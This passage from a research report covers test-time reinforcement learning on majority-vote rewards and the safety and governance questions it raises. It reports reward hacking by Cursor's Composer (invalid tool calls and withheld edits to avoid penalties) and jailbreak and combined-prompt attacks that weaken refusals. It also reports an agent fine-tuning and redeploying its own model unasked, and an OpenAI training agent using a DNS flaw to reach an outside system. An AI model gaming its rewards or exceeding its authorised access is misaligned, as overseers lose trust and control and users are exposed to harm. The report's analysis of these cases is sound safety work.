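The check also covers only what ends up in the program, so running code can correct a calculation that the model habitually gets wrong, but not a misreading of the question. If a rollout leaves out the appetizer, a program that translates it faithfully also leaves it out and prints 96, and the wrong answer passes the check.

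Logic puzzles suit this approach better, because a solver can check a proposed solution against all the statements in the puzzle. On puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 52.1% accuracy. TTRL lowered that to 48.6%, while T3RL with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

### Learning from separate labelled problems

Shen and colleagues' method, TRUER, uses correct answers from other questions to train a second model, the corrector, to score solutions from 0 to 9. Training gives extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers, the cases in which a vote misleads. They then freeze the corrector and start test-time training on different questions. The corrector scores the leading answer, and the program accepts it if the score is 5 or more. Otherwise, the runner-up gets the same check, and if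 it also fails, the program gives no reward.

One MATH-500 question asks for the smallest integer in the domain of √(x − 1)/(x − 2). The answer is 1, but the model tends to answer 3. TRUER rejected 3 and rewarded the minority answer 1 at three points in training. By the end, 24 of the TRUER model's 32 rollouts were correct, while all 32 from the TTRL model still gave 3. Repairs based on vote shares could not reliably make this correction.

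The researchers audited 2,880 votes from a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a 4-billion-parameter corrector, and found that TRUER replaced a wrong majority with the correct answer only 48 times. It withheld the reward for a wrong majority 357 times and for a correct majority 99 times. On one question, it rejected the wrong majority on all eight passes but never found a correct answer to reward, and the model never learned the correct answer.

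TRUER improved on TTRL in all nine tested combinations of model, benchmark and corrector. The clearest evidence is for Qwen3-1.7B on 40 AMC problems, with three random training seeds. The average score was 55.4 with TTRL, 60.0 with TRUER and 64.7 with true answers, so the corrector closed about half the gap.

The method needs labelled problems (130 for the main MATH-500 experiment), a separate round of training for the corrector, and about 24% more time per update on a dedicated additional processor. Shen and colleagues also trained TTRL for longer, until it had used as much computing time as TRUER's test-time stage. TRUER still scored higher in all five comparisons, but by no more than about 1 point in three of them. The largest difference was on AMC, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 60.2 with TRUER and 47.5 with TTRL.

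Some of the outside information came from the corrector's size rather than from the labels. On AMC, Qwen3-1.7B scored almost as high with an untrained 4-billion-parameter corrector (59.2) as with a trained one (59.4). On AIME 2024, an untrained corrector no larger than the model itself lowered the score from TTRL's 20.2 to 19.0, while a trained one of the same size raised it to 21.5.

People can also label some of the training questions. Shen and colleagues describe CARE, a 2026 method that chooses which questions to send for labelling by estimating how reliable the model's answer is and how much a correction would help. This is the most direct repair for the labelled questions, but it requires people during training. CARE also relies partly on signals from the model to choose questions, and these can be misleading where the model is confidently wrong. When every rollout is wrong, a label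 prevents a bad update but gives the model no correct rollout to reinforce.

### Which repairs treat the cause?

Benchmark scores don't settle this. The table compares TTRL with three of the repairs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Method | Information from outside the model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | None | 15.8 | 73.0 |
| DARE | None | 19.8 | 73.6 |
| DDRL without final fine-tuning | None | 20.2 | 74.6 |
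| DDRL | None | 25.0 | 80.7 |
| T3RL | Results of running code | 20.8 | 74.6 |

Majority fine-tuning scores highest, although it adds no information. It encourages the model to give the answers it already favours more consistently, which can raise scores a lot on these benchmarks. Such a gain is little evidence of how well the method works on questions where the favoured answer is wrong.

Methods that just reweight or filter votes address sampling error directly, but they only delay the effects of model bias. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 and measured the share of AMC problems it solved at least once in 16 tries. That share was 67.5% before training, 54.2% after TTRL and 60.2% after SCRL, so SCRL's stricter rules slowed the loss of alternative answers without stopping it. TTRL-Guard, frozen labels and training on easier questions belong in the same class. Early stopping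 uses a few known answers, but only to decide when to stop training. Rewording questions falls in between, since it can remove errors tied to a particular wording but leaves the model as the only source of answers.

Delay can still help considerably when most wrong majorities are narrow. In Shen and colleagues' audit, a simple rule that ignored close votes would have removed 75% of the rewards for wrong answers and kept 94% of those for right ones. The trained corrector removed 73% and kept 98%. For that model and benchmark, training the corrector on labelled problems gave only a modest improvement over the simple rule.

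Code checks, correctors and human labels can address the cause of errors, but only errors they can detect, and mostly while some rollouts still give the right answer, so they are most useful early in training. Repairs that don't use an outside check could help by preserving minority answers until such a check can test them. A system could combine the two, for example by using fixed advantages with votes weighted by code checks.

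## What changes when the inputs come from live users?

Most experiments with self-generated rewards use a fixed set of questions. In a running service, each question usually arrives once and the user expects an answer within seconds. Topics change without warning, and some users try to make the model misbehave.

### The cost of training on each question

On AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 30 problems and trained for 80 episodes. They don't define an episode, but Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026), in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, treat it as one pass over the set. On that reading, the run needed:

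30 problems × 64 responses × 80 passes = 153,600 responses

That is 5,120 responses per problem. An ordinary service would generate one, and a majority vote without training would need 64. Each response could have up to 3,072 tokens, so the run could have generated up to 470 million tokens.

*Hi-TTRL* (2026), which adds hints to TTRL, also measured how much compute the original method uses. Running TTRL with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024 took 48.8 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor), or about 1.6 GPU-hours per problem for a very small model. The run would take about six hours on eight processors, the number Zuo and colleagues used.

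In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), TTRL cost $76 on one set of agent tasks and $108 on another, at $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the AIME run would cost about $98, or a little over $3 per problem.

Even a single update is slow for a chat service. Shen and colleagues recorded about 177 seconds for each TTRL update on their MATH problems. Most of that time is probably spent generating rollouts. In *TTRSD*, generating 111 tokens took 96.5% of a 13.6-second training step on a single output from a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model. Generating many outputs at once is much more efficient, but speeding up the weight updates would still save little time.

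A service could justify this expense more easily if training on one person's question also improved its answers to thousands of other questions. It could then train in the background on a sample of questions, so nobody would have to wait.

### Learning from a stream

Dorovatas and colleagues tested a method called ELM on a true stream, in which the model sees each problem once, in order, and answers before any training on it. They argue that updating the whole model after every question would take too much computation and could overwrite its existing abilities. ELM therefore leaves the weights frozen and trains a small "memory" for each problem, a set of 20 vectors that the system can place in front of a later question. These vectors amount to about 0.001% of the model's parameters and, unlike written notes, aren't human-readable.

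After answering a problem, the system trains its memory for 10 steps with majority-vote rewards and 8 rollouts per step. This takes 80 responses, one sixty-fourth as many as TTRL uses on AIME. When a new problem arrives, the system retrieves the memory of the most similar earlier problem and answers both with and without it. If the two answers differ, a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade mathematics chooses between them.

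By the end of the MATH-500 stream, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had scored 51.4% with ELM, compared with 45% without memories. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 67% to 72.6%. In the same paper, ordinary TTRL with the whole test set available in advance reached 45.6% for Llama and 67.2% for Qwen. On AIME 2024, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher with TTRL (20%) than with ELM (13%). AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, which leaves little time to build up useful memories.

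The grading model adds outside information, so these gains don't come from self-generated rewards alone. It is needed because memories can also cause errors. Even among the five most useful memories on the AMC problems, about a fifth of the answers whose correctness changed went from right to wrong. But a bad memory can affect only the questions that retrieve it.

*Learning While Acting* (2026) describes LifeSkill, an agent system that also learns from a stream. One model carries out tasks, and a second extracts reusable skills from failed attempts. The second model is rewarded when a verifier finds that its skills improve the results. The first is then trained on successful attempts with the skill instructions removed, so that it learns to act without them. LifeSkill shows that an agent can update during a stream, but because it relies on a verifier, it doesn't show that the agent's own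 verdicts would be a good enough reward.

### Forgetting earlier skills

*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* trained Qwen3-0.6B without labels on competition mathematics, then general knowledge, then medical questions, and tested it on all three throughout the 3,000 training steps. As the subject changed, models trained with TTRL or one of two variants lost more of their earlier skills than a model trained with ESRL, the paper's own method.

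ESRL makes 16 slightly altered copies of the model, collects one answer from each, and uses the majority answer to train a central model. The copies stay centred on a saved version of the central model, which the system replaces after every block of questions. Using altered copies gives more varied answers than sampling repeatedly from one model, and a single bad update doesn't immediately affect every copy. But ESRL's mathematics score also declined, though more slowly, after training moved on to other subjects.

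Some of the decline came before the subject changed. With two questions per update, ESRL's accuracy on MATH-500 rose quickly to about 45%, then fell to 27% while it was still training on mathematics. With 20 questions per update, accuracy rose smoothly but reached only about 10%. The researchers suggest that a few informative questions can have a large effect in a small batch, but so can wrong pseudo-labels. TTRL showed a similar pattern. A service that updates after every few questions would therefore learn faster but less reliably than one that waits for a large batch.

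*Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026) measured forgetting within mathematics. Its method, SST, updates a model on one branch of mathematics after another and is meant to limit forgetting. Even so, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost as much as 8.7 points on algebra, 8.0 on counting and probability, and 4.6 on geometry after updates on later branches. Some of the lost skill returned when a later branch used similar procedures. The researchers tried four orders of the branches and found no sign that the results depended on a favourable one, though they note that four orders can't rule this out.

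Live users' requests mix subjects such as algebra and geometry, rather than arriving one subject at a time. This might reduce forgetting, because old subjects keep coming back, but it also puts unrelated requests into the same update. Neither experiment tests mixed requests.

### Training on users' reactions

At least one company already updates a deployed model several times a day. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on real use. Each cycle takes about five hours:

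1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It updates all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests and looks for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

These rewards come from people's reactions, not from the model's confidence or its agreement with itself. A user who keeps an edit, or complains about it, gives the system information the model didn't have. Cursor's account is therefore not an example of a provider updating a served model on self-generated rewards. It also doesn't rule out that some provider does this, since companies don't have to publish how they train.

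Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains are modest, and the company gives no baseline rates. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and progress requires large batches. They also keep the cycle short so that the data comes from the version being trained or one nearly identical to it.

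Cursor prefers real use partly because simulations are imperfect. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the two.

Rewards from users didn't prevent reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits.

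Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide from real users, who complain when their work doesn't get done. Their argument holds for failures that users notice, but a user may keep an edit that has a hidden security flaw, and the system would then reward that edit.

### A bad update outlasts the conversation

A model with fixed weights that leaves the appetizer out of a restaurant bill gives one user the wrong total, but if the service trains shared weights on a majority vote for that total, the same omission becomes more likely for everyone who later asks a similar question. None of them can see the conversation that caused the error. The operator could restore an earlier version of the weights, but this would remove any useful updates made since and wouldn't correct the answers people had already received. Removing the original question from the training data wouldn't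 be enough, because the altered model's answers would already have been counted in majority votes on later questions. Separate weights or memories for each user would confine the damage, but the service would lose the benefit of learning from everyone.

When training updates persist, an attacker's prompt could also change how the model responds to other people, whereas tricking a fixed model produces only one bad response.

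### Harmful requests in the training data

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Khattar, Rashid and colleagues tested what happens when TTRL trains on harmful requests along with mathematics. They used five instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For every ten AMC problems, they added six jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, then judged the models' responses to other jailbreak prompts from the same collection. The attack success rate is the percentage of responses judged harmful.

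Training on mathematics alone had little effect on this rate, except in one case, where it fell from 35% to 5%. The table shows the rate before and after training with each of three collections of jailbreak prompts added.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Prompts tuned against Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
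| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies what a model already tends to do, making fairly safe models safer and vulnerable ones more harmful. The table supports the claim about fairly safe models much better than the claim about vulnerable ones. The rate fell in 13 of the 15 cases and rose in one. In the three cases where the model initially complied with most of the prompts, the rate rose in one, barely changed in another and fell to zero in the third.

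The way the program counts votes may explain this. When a response contained no mathematical answer, the program used the response's last token instead. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, whereas harmful responses end in many different ways. Suppose 47 of 64 responses comply and 17 refuse. If all 17 refusals share an ending and no more than a few of the compliant responses share any one ending, refusal wins the vote, even though the model complied nearly three-quarters of the time. If so, the increase in safety depends partly on an unintended effect of how the program extracts answers, and a different extraction rule could change it.

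Adding jailbreak prompts also made TTRL less effective at mathematics in all 15 cases. TTRL raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the AMC problems from 24.0% to 37.7% without the jailbreak prompts, but only to between 32.3% and 36.0% with them. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 22.0% to 31.5% without them but fell to between 18.1% and 21.7% with them. The researchers trained for 350 steps instead of 250 to make up for the added prompts. Based on the proportions in the mixture, the model still got about 12% less training on mathematics, which is too small a difference to explain a score below the starting point.

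The training logs show some models giving the same stock phrases in response to many different problems. One Llama model often called a question a classic problem and answered 0, much like the constant answers that other researchers found in long runs. A model that produces stock text may also write fewer harmful responses because it writes less of anything useful. A lower attack success rate could therefore reflect either stock text or better judgement, and it doesn't show whether the model began refusing harmless requests.

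### Ordinary requests can weaken refusals

When the researchers also replaced the jailbreak prompts with 50 ordinary instructions from a public dataset, the attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k rose for all five models. It went from 27% to 38% for the smallest Qwen model, from 9% to 22% for the smallest Llama model, and from 4% to 20% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The other two rose by 2 and 3 points. Gains in mathematics shrank again, by 0.4 to 14.6 points.

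This may be the more worrying result for a live service, because it requires no attacker. Khattar and colleagues suggest that training rewarded the models for following instructions, which made them more willing to follow harmful ones as well. This explanation is plausible, but a vote on the last token is a poor measure of whether a response followed an instruction. The experiment doesn't show which part of the reward caused the change.

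A deliberate attack was more effective. The researchers combined a harmful request and a mathematics problem in one prompt and told the model to answer both. The vote counted only the answer to the mathematics problem, so a response could comply with the harmful request and still earn the full reward. In a workshop version of the paper, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) report that the attack success rate for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 23% to nearly 35%. Its AMC accuracy was 19.1% after this training, compared with 37.7% after ordinary TTRL. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack success rate rose to 45% on a set of prompts that had almost never worked before.

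The attack was weaker when the researchers built the combined prompts from different collections. The Qwen model didn't become more harmful, and the Llama model became more harmful only temporarily. Every training input in these experiments also contained a harmful request, while an attacker on a busy service would control only a small share of the inputs. The results show that the reward can be exploited this way, but the experiments didn't test how many malicious users it would take.

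The researchers tried giving no reward unless the majority answer was a number. With ordinary jailbreak prompts, this defence prevented both the change in safety and the drop in mathematics performance for the one model they show. It failed against the combined prompts because those do produce a number. A filter that examined the request might do better, but the researchers didn't test one.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

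Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term "misevolution" for when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to unintended harmful behaviour. They compared several systems before and after self-training, including Absolute-Zero, in which a single model invents coding tasks and then solves them. Absolute-Zero models gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests after training. When they repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

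Another experiment used an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. Before this training, the agent refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it carried out those instructions and clicked on those sites.

These systems learn from tasks or curricula they generate rather than from majority votes, so their results are only indirect evidence about TTRL. Some of the Absolute-Zero models also began as base models, which hadn't had the usual safety training and so had less safe behavior to lose. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, majority-vote training on mathematics alone left safety mostly unchanged. The kind of task may therefore matter as much as self-training.

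Safety can also decline when the weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model work through a set of ordinary software problems three times and save a summary of its successful strategies. With this summary in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The summary didn't have to contain anything malicious to have this effect.

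In another test, the researchers gave several leading models of 2025 a history of cases and the feedback each had received. In more than 60% of new cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good feedback before but went against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a customer-service agent might offer unrequested refunds because earlier refunds had pleased customers. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the percentage doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

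## Does a boundary between acting and training survive?

The coding agent that refused fewer harmful requests after saving notes on its successes never went through a training run, yet using it changed its behaviour. Such cases blur the boundary between acting and training, partly because people can mean five different things by it:

- Learning ends before use begins.
- Users' inputs are not training data.
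- An output is an answer and not a lesson.
- What earns a reward does not depend on what the model does.
- The model that developers tested is the model that people use.

A chatbot with fixed weights meets all five conditions while it is deployed, although its developer may save conversations and train a later version on them. A system that trains itself while people use it can meet some of the conditions and fail others.

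### When learning ends

Developers traditionally freeze a model before release, an arrangement Niu and colleagues call "train-then-infer". Most products still work this way. In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that agents mostly don't learn from their users after release, so a recurring failure persists until people ship an update. They add that existing self-evolving agents change only text.

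*SIA-W*, a 2026 paper on self-improving agents, describes a system that first improves the tools, prompts and code around a model. Once these have matured, the system uses test-time reinforcement learning to change the model's weights, with rewards based on feedback from the task. On LawBench, where the task was to classify criminal charges, combining the two steps scored 16 percentage points higher than improving the surrounding code alone.

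TTRL's benchmark results fit the usual pattern of training first and answering afterwards better than its name suggests. The model trains on the test questions, but it finishes training before it gives the answers that count towards its score. A system that restores its original weights after each question also learns before it answers, and nothing it learns carries over to the next question. Only a system that keeps updating its weights without a reset has no point at which training ends.

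Cursor's coding model is harder to classify. Each version finishes learning before anyone uses it, but a new version can follow about five hours later. Cursor's cycle counts as training under Niu and colleagues' distinction between test-time improvement and offline pipelines, even though the model a programmer uses in the afternoon may have learned from that morning's work.

### Users' inputs as training data

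In TTRL, the question a user wants answered is also a training example. This makes the model harder to test, because the test itself can change the model.

Suppose a tester gives 500 questions to a model that updates after each one. The last answer comes from a model that has trained on the other 499, so the score doesn't describe any single set of weights. A different order could produce a different score, and on a second attempt the model would already have trained on the whole test. The tester can avoid these problems by turning learning off, but the score then describes only the starting model.

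The harmful prompts in a safety test would also become training data. When Khattar and colleagues mixed jailbreak prompts into majority-vote training, most of their models produced fewer harmful responses afterwards. A tester who left learning on might therefore measure a safer model than the one users get, especially if the operator restored the original weights after the test.

### Outputs as lessons

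For each question, TTRL samples 64 outputs and trains on 32 of them, but the user sees only one answer. A company that monitored only the answers it displayed would therefore miss nearly all of the text that changes the model.

Ordinarily, a bad answer has no further effect on the model if the user ignores it. In TTRL, the answer has already counted in a vote. If it matched the majority, the update may have made the model more likely to repeat it before anyone could object.

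SEAL separates the model's answers from its study material more than TTRL does. The model writes the study material as a separate text, so a person could read it and reject a false statement before the update. A person could also read TTRL's rollouts, but without the correct answer it would be hard to tell which ones the program should have rewarded.

### An output that helps to set its own reward

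Zuo and colleagues describe TTRL in the usual terms of reinforcement learning, writing that "the environment then provides a reward" based on whether an output matches the consensus. But this environment is a program that counts the model's own outputs, so each output helps determine which answer earns the reward.

The effect is easiest to see with three rollouts and two equally likely answers, A and B. Before anyone looks at the rollouts, A has a 50% chance of winning the vote. Once one rollout has chosen A, B can win only if both of the others choose B, which happens a quarter of the time:

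P(A wins | one rollout chose A) = 1 − (1/2)² = 75%

If that rollout had chosen B instead, A's chance would have been 25%. The table shows the reward for each choice.

| The other two rollouts | Chance | Reward for choosing A | Reward for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| One A and one B | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Both B | 25% | 0 | 1 |

Half the time, the other two rollouts disagree, so the remaining one determines the majority and earns the full reward whichever of the two answers it gives. With an answer key, it would earn 1 only if its answer were correct, and 0 otherwise.

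A single rollout has less influence on the majority answer as the vote grows. If two answers are equally likely, one rollout choosing A raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 64% in a vote of nine, but only to 55% in a vote of 65. The influence is smaller still when one answer is clearly ahead. If the model gives A 60% of the time, a single rollout in a vote of 65 casts the deciding vote less than 3% of the time. One output therefore has little control over its own reward in TTRL's 64-answer votes, except on closely contested questions, and more control in the eight-answer votes that many experiments use.

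### What the update gives credit for

Suppose the three rollouts answer A, A and B. A is the majority answer, so the group-relative advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. If the first rollout had answered B, the majority answer would have been B and the advantages +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. The first rollout gets +0.71 either way, but its answer determines which of the other two the update reinforces and which it penalises.

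The usual update credits a rollout for its full reward, including any part that resulted from its own vote. It doesn't credit the rollout for changing the other rewards in the group, which affect its advantage only through the group's mean and standard deviation.

When A and B are equally likely, these pushes cancel on average. When A has a probability of 60%, a rollout that chooses A receives an average reward of 0.84 and one that chooses B receives 0.64, so training tends to widen A's lead.

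TTRL trains on only 32 of its 64 outputs, so it could remove the direct effect without more sampling by taking the vote among the other 32. No output used for training would then count toward its own label. The smaller vote would be slightly less reliable, however, and every label would still come from the current model.

The influence also continues beyond the group, because each update affects the answers in the next vote. The update uses only the current group's rewards, so it doesn't explicitly reward an output for making later votes easier to win. Lock-in still happens, because each update makes the winning answer more likely.

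Another question is whether a model could learn to influence its later training because doing so was rewarded. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommendation system whose developers measure how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system could improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. They call a change in the inputs caused by an algorithm's own behaviour auto-induced distributional shift. An incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there.

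A different learning algorithm or training regime could reveal a hidden incentive. TTRL's update treats each group separately, but an agent's task might last through several updates. If the agent's reward covered the whole task, an early action that made later rewards easier to earn would get credit for them. Evidence about whether a vote is accurate doesn't settle whether this would happen in practice.

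### Actions that start training

In TTRL, developers decide in advance that training will happen. An agent with the right tools can also start training as one of its actions.

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security firm Irregular in September 2026, describes controlled experiments with one model in two roles. One copy powered an application that translated plain-language requests into a made-up query language, and another powered a coding agent that maintained the application. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and, without mentioning training, asked it to make the system handle requests correctly.

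The agent identified the model it shared with the application as the cause, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version. The change therefore affected both the application and every later copy of the agent.

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

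The setup made training an unusually natural choice, because the application had failed every test request in the query language and the agent had access to everything it needed to train and install a replacement. The result is weak evidence about a chatbot that can't access its own weights. But it shows that an agent told to fix a problem can start a training run unless someone rules that out.

The side effects could outlast the repair. In Irregular's experiments, an updated model retained sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the source. Self-modification also removed a refusal the model had learned. The researchers note that training and deployment can each be a legitimate engineering step, but together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. They recommend controls on whether an agent may modify a model and on how people evaluate and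 approve the result.

### Training that acts on the world

The separation can also fail during training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to act. If the model's tools reach beyond the training environment, its actions can have consequences outside it.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a training task that involved search used a DNS flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

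No user had asked this agent for anything, but its output still reached someone else's system. According to the report, OpenAI controls research strictly partly because training involves very large numbers of actions that people don't check individually. A model therefore starts acting before its release and can continue learning afterward.

### European law on systems that keep learning

Regulators care most about the last of the five conditions, that people use the model that developers tested, because an approval is of little use if the product then changes. The European Union's AI Act has rules for such changes in "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or grade exams, but these rules don't cover every chatbot.

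Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, it must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Three provisions then apply to later changes:

- Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.
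- Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system keeps learning, changes to the system and its performance don't count if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.
- Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations. Developers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

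The Act permits a system to learn after release, as long as the changes stay within limits the provider set beforehand.

If a hiring tool trains on the majority verdict among its own assessments of each applicant, its provider could specify the training method, the number of updates and a minimum accuracy, but not which verdicts would get a majority, because that depends on the applicants and on earlier updates. The Act doesn't make clear whether describing the method would count as determining the changes in advance. A tested minimum accuracy seems to fit the wording better, since the exception covers the system's performance as well as the system.

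If the tool slightly favours graduates of one university, verdicts favouring them get more votes, and training strengthens the preference. The feedback rule would also require the provider to take measures against this loop. A larger vote wouldn't help, because it would only reveal the existing preference more reliably.

None of these duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

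### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar solution for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan along with its device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan have three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The plan can cover both automatic updates and updates that people make.

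For a device that finds tumours in scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner. The protocol might require each new version to reach a set accuracy on scans with known diagnoses. If a version fell short, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan.

Self-generated rewards only partly fit this arrangement. They remove the need for correct answers during training, but the manufacturer still needs known diagnoses to test the result. It might need far fewer of them. In experiments with Self-Rewarded Training, a small labelled sample was enough to decide when to stop training.

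### Review before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies a similar principle inside a company. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

The safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its frontier models without an internet connection. Once employees use a model for real work, the model can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates misuse across accounts.

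A frontier model that trained on its users' questions wouldn't fit any of these stages. It would have to stay cut off from the internet while it trained, but its users would have to be able to reach it. OpenAI's safeguards keep the uncertain behaviour of a model in training separate from the exposure of a released one, and this model would combine them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration. If a frontier model learned continually from its users, the service itself would be the training run, so under the same principle the company would need this documentation to keep the model learning.

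Scheduled reviews suit slower changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will reassess at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. At its pace of one cycle every five hours, Cursor would produce about 870 new versions in six months. The framework also requires a revised report if further training changes a model's capabilities, even if the six-month review isn't due yet, but someone would have to notice the change.

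OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A fixed test describes only the weights that were tested, so monitoring can help by covering the current weights after they change. However, it detects a problem only after the behaviour has occurred.

### What a test before release can miss

A release gate can miss small drops in accuracy. Suppose a company tests each version on 500 questions, and the model gets about 80% of them right. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the test can't reliably detect a drop of 0.2 points. At one version every five hours, the company could release about 34 a week. If each one lost 0.2 points, the model would be almost 7 points worse by the end of the week.

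If the company compared each version only with the previous one, it could miss the whole decline. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the decline, at least for the abilities the test covers.

A gate would still let through losses in areas it doesn't measure. When Khattar and colleagues added ordinary instructions to majority-vote training, their models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. A gate that tested only mathematics wouldn't have detected this, and one that tested only harmful requests wouldn't detect that a model had begun to refuse harmless ones.

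### What resets, frozen labellers and gates restore

Restoring the weights after each question, taking labels from a frozen copy of the model, and testing each version before release solve different problems.

| Condition | Restoring the weights | Frozen labeller | Tested versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning ends before use begins | Not within a question, but nothing carries over | No | Yes, for each version |
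| Users' inputs are not training data | No, but the effect ends with the question | No | No |
| An output is not a lesson | No, but the lesson lasts for one question | No | No, but people can review its effects first |
| What earns a reward doesn't depend on what the model does | No | Yes | No |
| The tested model is the one people use | Only the starting weights | No | Yes |

Restoring the weights after each question limits a bad update's damage to one answer, but it also gives up much of the benefit. Training on one question alone rarely corrected the answer in the 25-question experiment, and much of TTRL's improvement seems to come from training on other questions, which a reset erases. The system must also repeat the training whenever a similar question arrives.

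Freezing the labeller stops training rollouts from affecting their own labels. In the example with two equally likely answers, A has a 50% chance of becoming the label whichever answer a rollout produces. But the labels can no longer improve with the model, so training can never correct the labeller's original errors.

A frozen labeller also needs more computation on a live stream, because the operator must keep running the original model to label new questions by majority vote. If the original model generated 64 answers for the vote and the current model generated 32 for training, each question would need 96 answers instead of TTRL's 64.

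If the operator tests each version before deploying it, the model in use is again the one that was tested. But testing delays each update, so the person whose question contributed to it gets an answer from the earlier version. The operator must also maintain a set of tests with known answers, which self-generated rewards were meant to make unnecessary.

An operator could use a frozen labeller, so that the model couldn't influence its own labels, and release each version only after its training had ended and its weights had been tested. But users' inputs would still be training data, and the model would still learn from its own outputs, because the purpose of the method is to train on the questions people ask.

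### Does the boundary still matter?

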